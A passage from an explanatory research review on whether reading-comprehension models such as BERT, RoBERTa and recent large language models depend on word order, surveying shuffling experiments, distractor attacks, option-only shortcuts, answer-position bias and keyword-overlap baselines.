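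| Model | Original accuracy (%) | With "A, B and C" (%) | With the sentence about the movie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.4 | 9.4 | 38.1 |
| BERT-large | 68.1 | 16.7 | 52.4 |
| ALBERT-base | 68.3 | 21.7 | 33.4 |
| ALBERT-large | 75.2 | 6.4 | 50.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 73.8 | 16.6 | 65.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 | 29.7 | 79.8 |

People had no such trouble. Twenty volunteers answered ten ordinary questions and ten with magnets, and were right 90% and 94% of the time.

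Accuracy drops sharply with "A, B and C", but models that score each option separately cannot check whether A, B and C are all true. The best they can do is learn how often such an option is right in the training data. The sentence about the movie is fairer evidence, because the passage alone is enough to reject it. It lowers accuracy by 23 points for BERT-base but only 5 for RoBERTa-large, so the better model depends less on this kind of preference.

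The preferences come from fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues scored 1,000 irrelevant options with each base model before and after training on RACE, and found no correlation between the two sets of scores. Adding a magnet to every training question as a fifth, always wrong option removed most of the effect. BERT-base then scored 57.6% with "A, B and C" among the options, up from 9.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly, from 61.4% to 60.1%. Its accuracy on RACE evidently did not depend on the preference for magnets. The experiment shows that preferences independent of the passage exist and can override the right answer, but the option-only scores are a better guide to how much they contribute on normal questions.

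SWAG's options came from a language model trained on a collection of books that was also part of BERT's pretraining text. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that this overlap helps BERT recognise the right ending, which would explain why it scores 62.1% from the options alone.

However, models do not always rely on a writing habit when they answer correctly from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 large language models only the options of questions from ARC and two other exam collections. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Some of the written reasoning was shallow. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the engine to a gas stove, the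 model no longer chose the correct answer.

In other cases the models inferred the question. When they tried this on ARC, their guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% if they answered wrongly. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options and their guess at the question is wrong. BERT writes no reasoning to check this way, so its 34.9% on RACE may include both shortcuts and correct guesses at the question.

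### Lowering the floor

Better distractors make questions harder to answer without the passage. Berzak and colleagues wrote OneStopQA, a set of questions in which one distractor reflects a misreading of the relevant lines, another refers to a different part of the passage, and the third is plausible but has no support in the text. RoBERTa-large scores 86.0% on it with the passage and 37.2% without, so the passage adds 49 points, compared with 36 on RACE. When they deleted only the lines needed for the answer, accuracy fell to 41.1%, so almost all of the passage's contribution came from those lines.

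Extractive questions have a low floor because the model has no options to choose from. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four OLMo language models, answering in their own words without the passage, got only 2 to 6% of SQuAD 1.1 questions right. On SQuAD 2.0, where "unanswerable" is an acceptable reply, they got more than half right. BERT cannot mark an answer without a passage, but Sugawara and colleagues removed the question instead and got an F1 of 12.0 on SQuAD 1.1. After subtracting that floor, 30% of the model's score survives the full word shuffle, which is not far below the uncorrected 39%, whereas the correction matters much more for multiple-choice tests.

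Researchers can also write texts whose content no model could have learned in training. For *CL-bench* (2026), experts wrote material containing new or very obscure knowledge. Without the text, GPT-5.1, then the best model on the benchmark, solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks.

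## What does a model learn when it is trained on shuffled text?

Most of the scores so far come from models trained on intact passages. Such a model may depend heavily on word order just because its training passages had it, even if it could have learned to answer nearly as well without it. Training on shuffled examples tests how well a model can learn to answer a dataset's questions without word order.

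### Scrambled lessons, intact exams

Si and colleagues trained BERT-large on shuffled text but did not shuffle the answer options or any of the test data. They used RACE, DREAM, two versions of MCTest, MCScript and a harder successor to MCScript.

| Test set | Normal training (%) | Passages shuffled | Questions shuffled | Both shuffled | Questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, middle school | 75.6 | 63.2 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 57.7 |
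| RACE, high school | 64.7 | 56.6 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| MCTest, 160 stories | 74.7 | 60.2 | 70.8 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| MCTest, 500 stories | 69.3 | 50.8 | 62.9 | 49.2 | 59.5 |
| MCScript | 87.7 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| MCScript2.0 | 83.9 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 77.0 | 80.2 |
| DREAM | 62.8 | 46.8 | 50.5 | 41.2 | 62.2 |

A model can reach part of this accuracy without any passages in training, so a model trained that way is the fairer baseline. On the middle-school questions, training on intact passages adds 27.5 points over that baseline, and training on shuffled passages adds 15.1, or 55% as much. Shuffled passages give 39% of the intact-passage gain on the high-school questions, 89% on MCScript and 23% on DREAM. A model can evidently still learn from shuffled passages which passage words tend to go with which right options.

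Si and colleagues conclude that BERT does not need correct syntax to solve these tasks, but their experiment shows only that BERT can learn much of the task from ungrammatical training examples. BERT's pretraining text and the test passages were in normal order, so the model could still use word order when it answered.

On DREAM, a model trained with shuffled questions scores 50.5%, while one trained with no questions scores 62.2%. Missing information cannot explain the lower score, because a shuffled question contains more information than no question. Either the shuffled questions taught the model something that misled it on normal ones, or that training run went badly. A low score after shuffled training is therefore weak evidence that a dataset needs word order, but a high score is good evidence that a model can learn the dataset largely without it.

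### How much of the test-time drop is unfamiliarity?

To separate unfamiliarity from lost information, Sugawara and colleagues retrained BERT on shuffled passages before testing it on them.

| Dataset | Intact | Full word shuffle, test only | Full word shuffle, training and test | Share of the drop recovered | Within-sentence shuffle, test only | Within-sentence shuffle, training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
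| RACE | 68.8 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 18% | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| ARC | 52.7 | 47.4 | 46.6 | none | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| MCTest | 87.8 | 47.2 | 55.3 | 20% | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| MultiRC | 78.0 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 42% | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| SWAG | 85.4 | 78.6 | 83.6 | 74% | 80.3 | 84.0 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 35.9 | 68.0 | 58% | 62.1 | 82.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 81.9 | 52.4 | 80.6 | 96% | 64.4 | 80.3 |
| HotpotQA | 63.6 | 23.6 | 46.1 | 56% | 43.1 | 66.8 |
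| CoQA | 77.4 | 29.8 | 52.9 | 49% | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| DuoRC | 58.4 | 25.4 | 40.2 | 45% | 35.9 | 47.7 |

On average, the retrained models reach 80.1% of the intact score under the full word shuffle, up from 61.6% without retraining, and 91.8% under the within-sentence shuffle, up from 78.5%. Retraining thus recovers about half of the average loss under the full shuffle and about three fifths under the within-sentence shuffle.

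Retraining on shuffled text gets the model used to scrambled passages, but it also lets the model learn a new method suited to them, which the normally trained model may never have used. The share of lost accuracy that retraining recovers is therefore more likely to overstate the effect of unfamiliarity than to understate it.

On RACE, retraining recovers only 3 of the 17 points lost to the full word shuffle, so most of that drop seems to come from losing information that this model could use. The share of the passage's contribution that survives the shuffle rises from 38% to 49%, using the same no-passage score of 41.0% as before. The within-sentence figure for RACE is less informative because training stopped before it converged.

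Scores recover more on the extractive datasets, but there the shuffling may reveal where the answer starts and ends. Because the shuffled segments are as long as the correct answer, the answer is always exactly one of them. A retrained model could learn to look for a readable fragment with a break at each end, which leaves far fewer candidates than an intact passage does. This might explain why the retrained HotpotQA model scores higher on passages with shuffled sentences (66.8) than the normal model does on intact ones (63.6).

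On SQuAD 2.0, the near-complete recovery is again partly due to the unanswerable questions. The retrained model scores 97.1 on those, compared with 79.9 for the normally trained model on intact passages. On the answerable questions it scores 63.6, compared with 82.6. That is still far above the 9.1 that the normally trained model scored on the same shuffled passages, which supports the suspicion that the normally trained model scored so low largely because it declined to answer.

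In both RACE experiments, the model learns from shuffled passages. Si and colleagues' model scores about 58.5% when it reads intact passages, pooling the middle-school and high-school questions. Sugawara and colleagues' model scores 54.7% when it reads shuffled ones. The test questions differ, so the four-point gap is only suggestive, but one would expect such a gap if BERT kept some use of word order from pretraining.

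### Shuffling the pretraining text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the pretraining text itself to find out how much pretraining contributes. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, they took the 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia used to pretrain the original BERT and rearranged the words in every sentence so that none kept its position. They pretrained RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) from scratch on this text, then fine-tuned it on normal text.

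They also trained several models for comparison. One was trained on shuffled sentences in which groups of up to four words stayed together. Another was trained on words shuffled across stretches of up to 512 tokens, which is closer to shuffling all the words in a passage. A third was trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so the words in a "sentence" had no connection to each other. A fourth was trained on normal text but had no position embeddings.

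None of the tasks involves a full reading passage. The closest is QNLI, in which the model is given a question from SQuAD and a sentence, and decides whether the sentence contains the answer. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In PAWS, it decides whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. For example, "Ann lent Beth a bicycle" and "Beth lent Ann a bicycle" have different meanings.

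| Pretraining text | QNLI (%) | MNLI (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled in groups of up to four words | 91.7 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled within sentences | 89.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Shuffled within 512 tokens | 85.0 | 77.6 | 77.3 |
| Random words by frequency | 66.9 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| Normal, no position embeddings | 77.6 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| No pretraining | 62.2 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

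Pretraining on shuffled sentences lowers accuracy by an average of only 3.3 points across all the tasks scored by accuracy. Sinha and colleagues argue that the drop is small because the model still learns a great deal about which words occur together, which gives fine-tuning a good starting point. To predict the hidden word "bus" in "down the Beth because had a ___ lent bicycle broken Ann", for example, a model can learn that "bus" often appears with "broken" and "down", in any order. Results from the comparison models fit this explanation. Accuracy falls when the shuffle spreads a sentence's words over 512 tokens, and it falls much further when the words have no connection at all.

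The model scored 89.7% on PAWS, a task that depends on word order, even though the words in its pretraining sentences had been shuffled. It must have learned to use word order from PAWS's own training examples. Sinha and colleagues checked this by also shuffling the fine-tuning data and the test data. For shuffled tests, they averaged over 100 random orders of each example.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Test | QNLI (%) | MNLI (%) | PAWS (%) |
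|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Normal | Normal | Shuffled | 81.1 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Normal | Shuffled | Shuffled | 87.5 | 80.0 | 65.2 |
| Normal | Shuffled | Normal | 89.3 | 83.0 | 72.0 |
| Shuffled | Normal | Normal | 89.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Shuffled | 88.2 | 79.8 | 63.2 |

On MNLI, fine-tuning on shuffled text recovers two thirds of the drop caused by shuffling at test time. On PAWS it recovers only 9%, because shuffling erases a distinction that training can't restore. As with RACE, models fine-tuned on shuffled text do better on normal text than on shuffled text.

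The model in the last row was never given a sentence in its normal order at any stage. It still correctly classifies whether a sentence answers a SQuAD question 88.2% of the time, only four points below the model given normal order throughout. Finding the relevant sentence is a large part of many reading questions, and it seems to need very little grammar. *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) similarly reports that, in search, a BERT model that ranks texts by their relevance to a query can perform comparably without the texts' syntactic order.

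Models pretrained on shuffled text are clearly worse at grammar. Before any fine-tuning, Sinha and colleagues tested whether the models could choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. On one set of sentences, the normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, where guessing gives 50%. Normal pretraining also let models learn the tasks more efficiently from small amounts of data, so fine-tuning on many examples can hide a weakness that would show up with few.

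### Traces of order in the shuffled text

Ravishankar and colleagues replied that the shuffled text still contained some order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words, so the pieces inside each longer word stayed in sequence, and a model could learn from them that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

The classifier that predicted which of two words came first from a normal RoBERTa's vectors also worked on the model trained on shuffled text, but its accuracy was lower, at 65 to 72%. This is evidence that the model represents word positions, but it doesn't show that the model has learned what word order means in English.

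To find where the regular structure in the position embeddings came from, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on 100,000 sentences. Only some of the structure remained when they shuffled word pieces instead of whole words. They suspected that the rest came from sentence length, because short and long sentences tend to use different words. The structure disappeared when they drew every sentence's words from the same pool, and it came back when they drew the words of short and long sentences mostly from two different pools.

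These traces help explain why the shuffled model does much better on PAWS than the model without position embeddings. Fine-tuning can teach a model what order means for a task only if the model can already use positions. When Ravishankar and colleagues added new position embeddings just before fine-tuning, results did not improve on four of five tasks. Shuffled pretraining text apparently contained enough order for the model to learn to use positions.

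Their other objection, to the choice of tasks, is more relevant to reading comprehension. They fine-tuned Sinha and colleagues' models on tasks with real passages, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), MultiRC, and ReCoRD (filling in a name missing from a statement about a news article).

| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled within sentences | Random words by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (accuracy, %) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
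| MultiRC (F1 over options, %) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.6 |
| MultiRC (every option of a question right, %) | 21.9 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| ReCoRD (F1, %) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 31.0 |

Fine-tuning and testing both used intact passages, so these are the losses that fine-tuning could not make up for. On ReCoRD the loss is 12 points. On MultiRC, F1 over single options barely changes, but the share of questions with every option right falls by nearly a third. Even so, word co-occurrence accounts for much of the benefit of pretraining. Measured from the random-word model's score, shuffled pretraining keeps 71% of that benefit on ReCoRD and about half on BoolQ.

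Pretraining on shuffled text lowers accuracy more on datasets that have been filtered to remove easier cues. Ravishankar and colleagues note that ReCoRD excludes questions that a model could answer from superficial cues. WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, was filtered in the same way, and shuffled pretraining lowers accuracy on it from 62.9% to 55.7%, where chance is 50%. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", both names fit the topic equally well, so a reader needs the word order to know who explained and who listened.

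### Training that requires word order

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for right answers, however it reaches them. If keywords are enough to answer most questions, training does little to make the model use word order for the rest. Some researchers have therefore changed the training to penalize models for ignoring word order.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) found in *Out of Order* that training models to capture word order improved their results on SQuAD 2.0 and most GLUE tasks. Models trained the usual way had therefore been missing some useful information about word order.

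In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) added a shuffled example for every normal one and trained models to label the shuffled ones invalid. They tested this on DROP, whose questions require reasoning over paragraphs, often with numbers. The larger of their two BERT-based models rejected at least 99% of shuffled passages and 95% of shuffled questions, but only 0.07% of intact examples. It largely kept its accuracy on intact questions.

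Detecting a shuffled passage is easier than using word order to find an answer, so a model that learns to reject shuffled passages may not read intact ones any differently. A test on sentence pairs gives some evidence that the training also helps with intact text. "The boy near the dog slept" ends with "the dog slept" but does not imply it. On pairs like this, where the first sentence does not imply the second, a normal BERT is right 0.6% of the time, and the one trained to reject shuffled text is right 38% of the time.

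## What happens when the answer options are shuffled?

Shuffling the options can mean scrambling the words inside an option or changing the order in which the options are listed. Scrambling the words, so that "The bus had broken down" becomes "down had the broken bus", tests whether a model's answer depends on the options being sentences. Changing only the order of the list tests whether the answer depends on an option's position. For BERT-type models, only scrambling the words can affect which option is chosen.

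### Scrambled distractors

Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on intact questions and then changed the distractors in the test. They left the passage, the question and the correct answer alone. In one of their RACE examples, Mike is often very tired after a day's work, and his wife Jenny stays at home because she doesn't have a job. One distractor is "she likes cooking". They built new distractors in four ways, which could turn this one into:

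- a scrambled sentence from the passage: "work tired a he often after is very day's"
- the distractor and a passage sentence, scrambled together: "tired she a work cooking after he likes very often day's is"
- a scrambled copy of the correct answer: "job a have she doesn't"
- the distractor and the correct answer, scrambled together: "job likes she a cooking doesn't she have"

For comparison, they also attached the passage sentence or the correct answer to the distractor without scrambling anything.

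| New distractors (accuracy, %) | MCTest, 500 stories | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | MCScript | MCScript2.0 | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test) | 69.3 | 75.6 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 62.8 |
| Passage sentence, scrambled | 36.7 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 30.6 |
| Distractor + passage sentence, scrambled | 43.4 | 58.8 | 50.3 | 29.9 | 25.5 | 59.3 |
| Distractor + passage sentence, readable | 19.1 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 35.2 |
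| Correct answer, scrambled | 63.6 | 49.1 | 44.1 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 41.2 |
| Distractor + correct answer, scrambled | 66.2 | 65.1 | 50.0 | 75.4 | 65.4 | 76.1 |
| Distractor + correct answer, readable | 38.5 | 60.1 | 43.6 | 79.2 | 69.6 | 47.9 |
| *Chance* | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

Scrambled passage sentences lower accuracy the most on average. On MCScript, which has two options per question, accuracy falls to 14.5%. BERT chooses the scrambled sentence on about 85% of the questions, when choosing at random would give about 50%. The effect is weaker on RACE, where BERT still chooses the correct answer over three scrambled sentences on almost half of the middle-school questions.

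Si and colleagues' conclusion that BERT "is not able to detect the correct word order or the grammar" is broader than their results support. When they attached a passage sentence to each distractor, accuracy on MCTest was 43.4% with scrambled distractors and 19.1% with readable ones. On DREAM it was 59.3% and 35.2%, respectively. On these two datasets, BERT evidently chose distractors more often when they were readable. Word order made almost no difference on RACE, and on MCScript BERT chose the scrambled distractors more often.

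When the wrong options are scrambled copies of the correct answer, all the options contain exactly the same words, so a rule that only counts words would score at chance. BERT is close to chance on both versions of MCScript, but it scores 49.1% on middle-school RACE and 63.6% on MCTest, where chance is 25%. On those two datasets it must be using the order of the words in the options. But it may only be favouring the option that reads as normal English, which doesn't require reading the passage.

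BERT's training also did not reward rejecting gibberish. Every wrong option in the training data was an ordinary phrase, so grammar did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Al-Negheimish and colleagues' models learned to reject nearly all shuffled passages once they were trained to do so. Because BERT scores each option separately, it cannot compare the options and pick the only readable one, as a person would at a glance.

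Readable distractors can also mislead a model, as Lin and colleagues' magnets did. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2021) used ALBERT to find phrases in each RACE passage that looked like answers, and kept as distractors three that shared few words with the correct answer. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 32.9%, and the largest ALBERT's fell from 86.0% to 52.0%. Paid annotators answered 95.9% of a sample correctly. In the 2019 experiment, BERT scored about 45% on RACE as a whole when the distractors were scrambled passage sentences. The two BERT figures do not isolate the effect of scrambling, because the readable phrases were chosen for their plausibility and the scrambled sentences at random.

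### One distractor, word by word

Si and colleagues also followed one question from MCScript2.0 while they built up its distractor one word at a time. The passage is about ordering pizza, and the question is when "they" brought the total of $38.25. The correct answer is "when pizza delivered" and the original distractor is "at the counter". The new distractor is a scrambled combination of "at the counter" and the passage sentence "Then, I found a number to call".

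The model starts with an empty distractor and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.893. By the end it gives it 0.099. With two options, the softmax makes the difference between their scores equal to

$$S_{\text{correct}} - S_{\text{distractor}} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. The correct answer's score stays the same throughout, so the whole change comes from the distractor. That makes it possible to work out how much each word added to the distractor's score:

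| Added to the distractor | Probability of the correct answer | Change in the distractor's score |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.893 | – |
| the . , Then I a | 0.794 | +0.77 |
| number | 0.458 | +1.52 |
| counter | 0.583 | −0.50 |
| at | 0.496 | +0.35 |
| found | 0.265 | +1.00 |
| to | 0.216 | +0.27 |
| call | 0.099 | +0.92 |

Three words from the passage sentence, "number", "found" and "call", account for 3.44 of the 4.33 total rise. Si and colleagues suggest that "number" has the largest effect because it fits the figure in the question. "Counter", the main word of the original distractor, lowers the score, so the model seems to have some evidence against that answer. This agrees with the table of attacks, where accuracy is higher on every dataset when the new distractor keeps the original one's words. But this is only one question, and the distractor gets longer with every added word, so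 one cannot tell from this example whether the model responds only to the passage words or also to length.

### Could length explain it?

A passage sentence is usually much longer than the distractor it replaces. Si and colleagues found correlations between the change in length and the change in accuracy of −0.64 on MCScript and −0.40 on middle-school RACE. They take this to mean that length is not the main reason for the drop. But a correlation of −0.64 is fairly strong, and if a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change, as it does in their results, longer distractors went with larger losses.

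The attacks themselves provide better evidence against length as the explanation. A scrambled copy of the correct answer is exactly as long as the original, but it still lowers accuracy on middle-school RACE by 26 points. A distractor with the correct answer attached is longer than the correct answer, yet the scrambled version lowers accuracy on MCTest by only 3 points. Length may add to the effect of the passage sentences, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

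The same attack raises accuracy on DREAM from 62.8% to 76.1%. Using only part of the attack lowers it, to 47.9% when the combined distractor is left readable and to 41.2% when the distractor is a scrambled copy of the correct answer without the original wrong words. DREAM's original distractors may be tempting because they are plausible replies, and BERT may find wrong words easier to reject in a broken sentence. If so, the score rose because the questions became easier, not because the model read the dialogues better.

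### Scrambling the correct answer too

In all these attacks, the correct answer stays readable. To find out whether a model needs grammatical options at all, an experimenter has to scramble every option. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, did this with SWAG's questions about what happens next in a video. They trained and tested BERT-large with the words of all four endings in random order:

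| Endings | With the context sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 86.7% | 74.8% |
| Scrambled | less than 10% lower | 60.4% |

BERT still chose correctly more than three quarters of the time when scrambling left no ending as a readable sentence. Zellers and colleagues conclude that it mostly relates the words of the context to the words of the ending. The scores without context fit this conclusion. Adding the context sentence raises the score by 11.9 points when the endings are readable and by at least 16 when they are scrambled, so matching words with the context seems to make up for some of the lost grammar.

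SWAG is an unusually favourable case, because a language model wrote its wrong endings and many of them can be identified by their vocabulary alone. No equivalent result seems to exist for RACE or another test with full passages. If accuracy on RACE held up with every option scrambled, the words of an option would usually be enough to identify it as the answer. This would not be very surprising, since a reader can easily tell that "down had the broken bus" means the bus had broken down. If accuracy collapsed, the model might depend on the grammar of the options, or the unfamiliar input might have lowered its accuracy. Retraining on scrambled options would help to distinguish these explanations. The most informative questions would have options that differ only in word order, such as "Ann lent Beth a bicycle" and "Beth lent Ann a bicycle". Scrambling makes these options equivalent, so any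 accuracy above chance would have to come from a flaw in the test.

### Changing the order of the list

Shuffling the answer options does not change which one a BERT-type model picks, unless two options tie exactly for the highest score, because the model scores each option separately and picks the highest. The RACE scores for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT therefore do not depend on where the correct answer appears in the list.

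Large language models usually get the question and all the options in one prompt and reply with a letter. Each option's vectors then depend on the options before it, and the model may also favour a letter regardless of the text beside it. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The question is what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answers A whichever of the four is listed as A. A test that used only the original order, where A is heat, would mark its answer correct.

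In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues tested ten open models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 knowledge questions in 57 subjects, without passages. They shuffled the answer options twice and counted a question as correct only if the model was right in both the original and the shuffled order. By this measure, scores fell by between 6.2% (Llama-3-70B-Instruct, from 80.3 to 75.3) and 27.2% (Falcon-40B-Instruct, from 54.7 to 39.8).

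This score cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and guessing alone lowers it. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among four options. Its ordinary accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$, but it is right in both orders only $k + (1-k)/16$ of the time. For Llama's accuracy of 80.3%, $k$ is 73.7% and the expected score is 75.4%, almost exactly its actual score, so guessing alone could account for its loss. Falcon's expected score is 43.4%, about four points above its actual one, so its answers depended on the order more than simple guessing would explain.

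Ok and colleagues later tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, including the middle-school part of RACE with its passages, and moved every option through every position. On the benchmarks with four or more options, accuracy varied by 16.7 points on average depending on which letter held the correct answer. More accurate models changed fewer of their answers (a rank correlation of −0.95). Changes were most common where a model's two leading options had similar probabilities, which suggests that order matters most when the model is unsure.

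Letting a model reason before it answers also reduces position bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put every correct MMLU answer at the same letter, and repeated the test for each of the four letters. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by 15.3 points between letters when it answered immediately, and by 5.1 when the prompt told it to think step by step. Adding five example questions to the prompt increased the gap to 56.9 points, so the prompt can cause much of the bias. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points without examples.

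The strongest models may answer differently when they get the same prompt twice, so their remaining answer changes are hard to tell from ordinary randomness. Ok and colleagues checked this on 535 MMLU questions. GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer on 1.6% of them when the order of the options changed and on 1.7% when the order stayed the same. The weaker GPT-6-luna changed its answer on 21.0% and 16.8%, respectively, so order had some effect.

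Total accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, 404 of them on reading passages. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before and 98.7% after, losing three correct answers and gaining two. The accuracy of a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters also changed little, from 56.7% to 57.5%, but it lost 150 correct answers and gained 158. Much of this was probably randomness, since the model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 35% of the questions. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reversed the options of 1,700 harder exam questions, and GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers and gained 62. Shuffling a passage can likewise turn some wrong answers into right ones, so the net loss on RACE may understate how many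 answers changed.

Newer models can be made insensitive to option order, as BERT is. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) worked with models that return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. They blocked attention between the options, so that each one could draw on the question but not on the other options. This removed the effect of order completely. It lowered accuracy by 1.1 points in a model trained without the block, and caused no loss on average in one trained with it.

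## Can keyword overlap explain the results?

A shuffled passage still contains every word of the original, so a program could answer from it by counting the words that each option shares with the passage. Si and colleagues favour this kind of explanation and conclude that fine-tuned BERT mainly learns which keywords lead to the right answer. How well it fits the results depends on whether the program counts over the whole passage, in which case shuffling makes no difference, or over a few neighbouring words, in which case shuffling can change the count.

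### Two ways to count

The simplest rule treats the passage as one collection of words. If $O_j$ is the set of words in option $j$ and $P$ is the set of words in the passage, the option's overlap is

$$\text{overlap}_j = \frac{|O_j \cap P|}{|O_j|},$$

and the rule picks the option with the highest value. *MCScript* (2018) and *DREAM* (2019), the papers that introduced those datasets, both include a baseline of this type.

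For "Why was a bicycle needed?", the option "The bus had broken down" scores 5/5 because all five of its words are in the passage. "The bus was full" scores 2/4, "The car had no fuel" 2/5 and "The road was closed" 1/4. For "Who lent the bicycle?", Ann and Beth both score 1/1, so under this rule the choice between them is a guess. The formula doesn't use word order, so shuffling the passage doesn't change any score.

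The other rule is the sliding window, which the creators of MCTest devised as a baseline. It combines the words of the question and the option into one set, $T_j = Q \cup O_j$, and moves a window of $|T_j|$ words along the passage. The option's score is the best total that any window reaches:

$$sw_j = \max_i \sum_{k=1}^{|T_j|} \begin{cases} \log\left(1 + \dfrac{1}{n(w_{i+k})}\right) & \text{if } w_{i+k} \in T_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

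Here $w_{i+k}$ is the passage word at position $i+k$ and $n(w)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the passage, so rarer words count for more.

The two rules differ once the passage has a second sentence, "Carl sold Dora a piano", and the options for "Who lent the bicycle?" are Ann, Beth, Carl and Dora. All four names are in the passage, so whole-passage overlap gives them the same score. The sliding window rule looks at five words at a time. The window "Ann lent Beth a bicycle" contains three of the words in Ann's set (Ann, lent, bicycle) and three of those in Beth's, but no window contains more than two of Carl's or Dora's. Each matching word occurs once in the passage and adds log 2, or 0.69, to the score, so Ann and Beth tie at 2.08, ahead of Carl and Dora at 1.39. After a full word shuffle, all four names are equally likely to land near "lent" and "bicycle", and the rule's chance of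 being right falls from 50% to 25%.

A variant of the sliding window also subtracts a penalty for distance. According to *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, Microsoft's results page for the dataset, the penalty should be the average distance from each question word to the nearest word of the option. In the bicycle passage, Ann and Beth are both next to "lent", but Beth is two words from "bicycle" and Ann is four, so the rule wrongly picks Beth.

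### How far counting gets

The sliding window does well on MCTest and badly on RACE. The table compares it on intact passages with the BERT-large models Si and colleagues trained.

| Test questions | Sliding window (%) | BERT-large (%) | Share of BERT's margin over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest, 160 stories | 58.3 | 74.7 | 67% |
| MCTest, 500 stories | 54.3 | 69.3 | 66% |
| RACE, middle school | 37.3 | 75.6 | 24% |
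| RACE, high school | 30.4 | 64.7 | 14% |

The distance penalty raises the MCTest scores to 68.0% and 59.9%. *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) reports 43.1% for the version with the penalty and 64.5% for BERT on a collection of Chinese multiple-choice questions, where chance is 27.2%.

Lai and colleagues got 32.2% on the whole of RACE with the sliding window. (Their text gives 37.3% for the whole dataset, but their results table shows this is the middle-school score.) BERT scores 51.7% on RACE after the full word shuffle, so it does far better on shuffled passages than the sliding window does on intact ones.

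Most of that difference does not involve the passage, because BERT scores 41.0% without one. The shuffled passage adds 10.7 points, not much more than the 7.3 points the sliding window gains over guessing. Literal matching could therefore account for part of BERT's gain from the shuffled passage. It is unlikely to account for all of it, since some of the questions the sliding window gets right are ones BERT can answer without the passage, and shuffling would lower the sliding window's score.

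Counting word overlap more carefully improves accuracy only a little. In *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015) added up the scores from windows of every length from 2 to 30 words and included matches across the whole story. On MCTest's training and development questions, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.7% for the smaller set of stories and from 63.0% to 63.6% for the larger one.

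The larger set is harder partly because it was designed to make whole-passage overlap less useful. Smith and colleagues explain that a right answer could appear in the story only if at least two wrong answers did too. Finding an answer's words somewhere in the story therefore helps little, and a program has to check which words are near them. This may be another reason why BERT's accuracy drops so much on MCTest when a full word shuffle separates neighbouring words.

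### Putting the distractors' words into the passage

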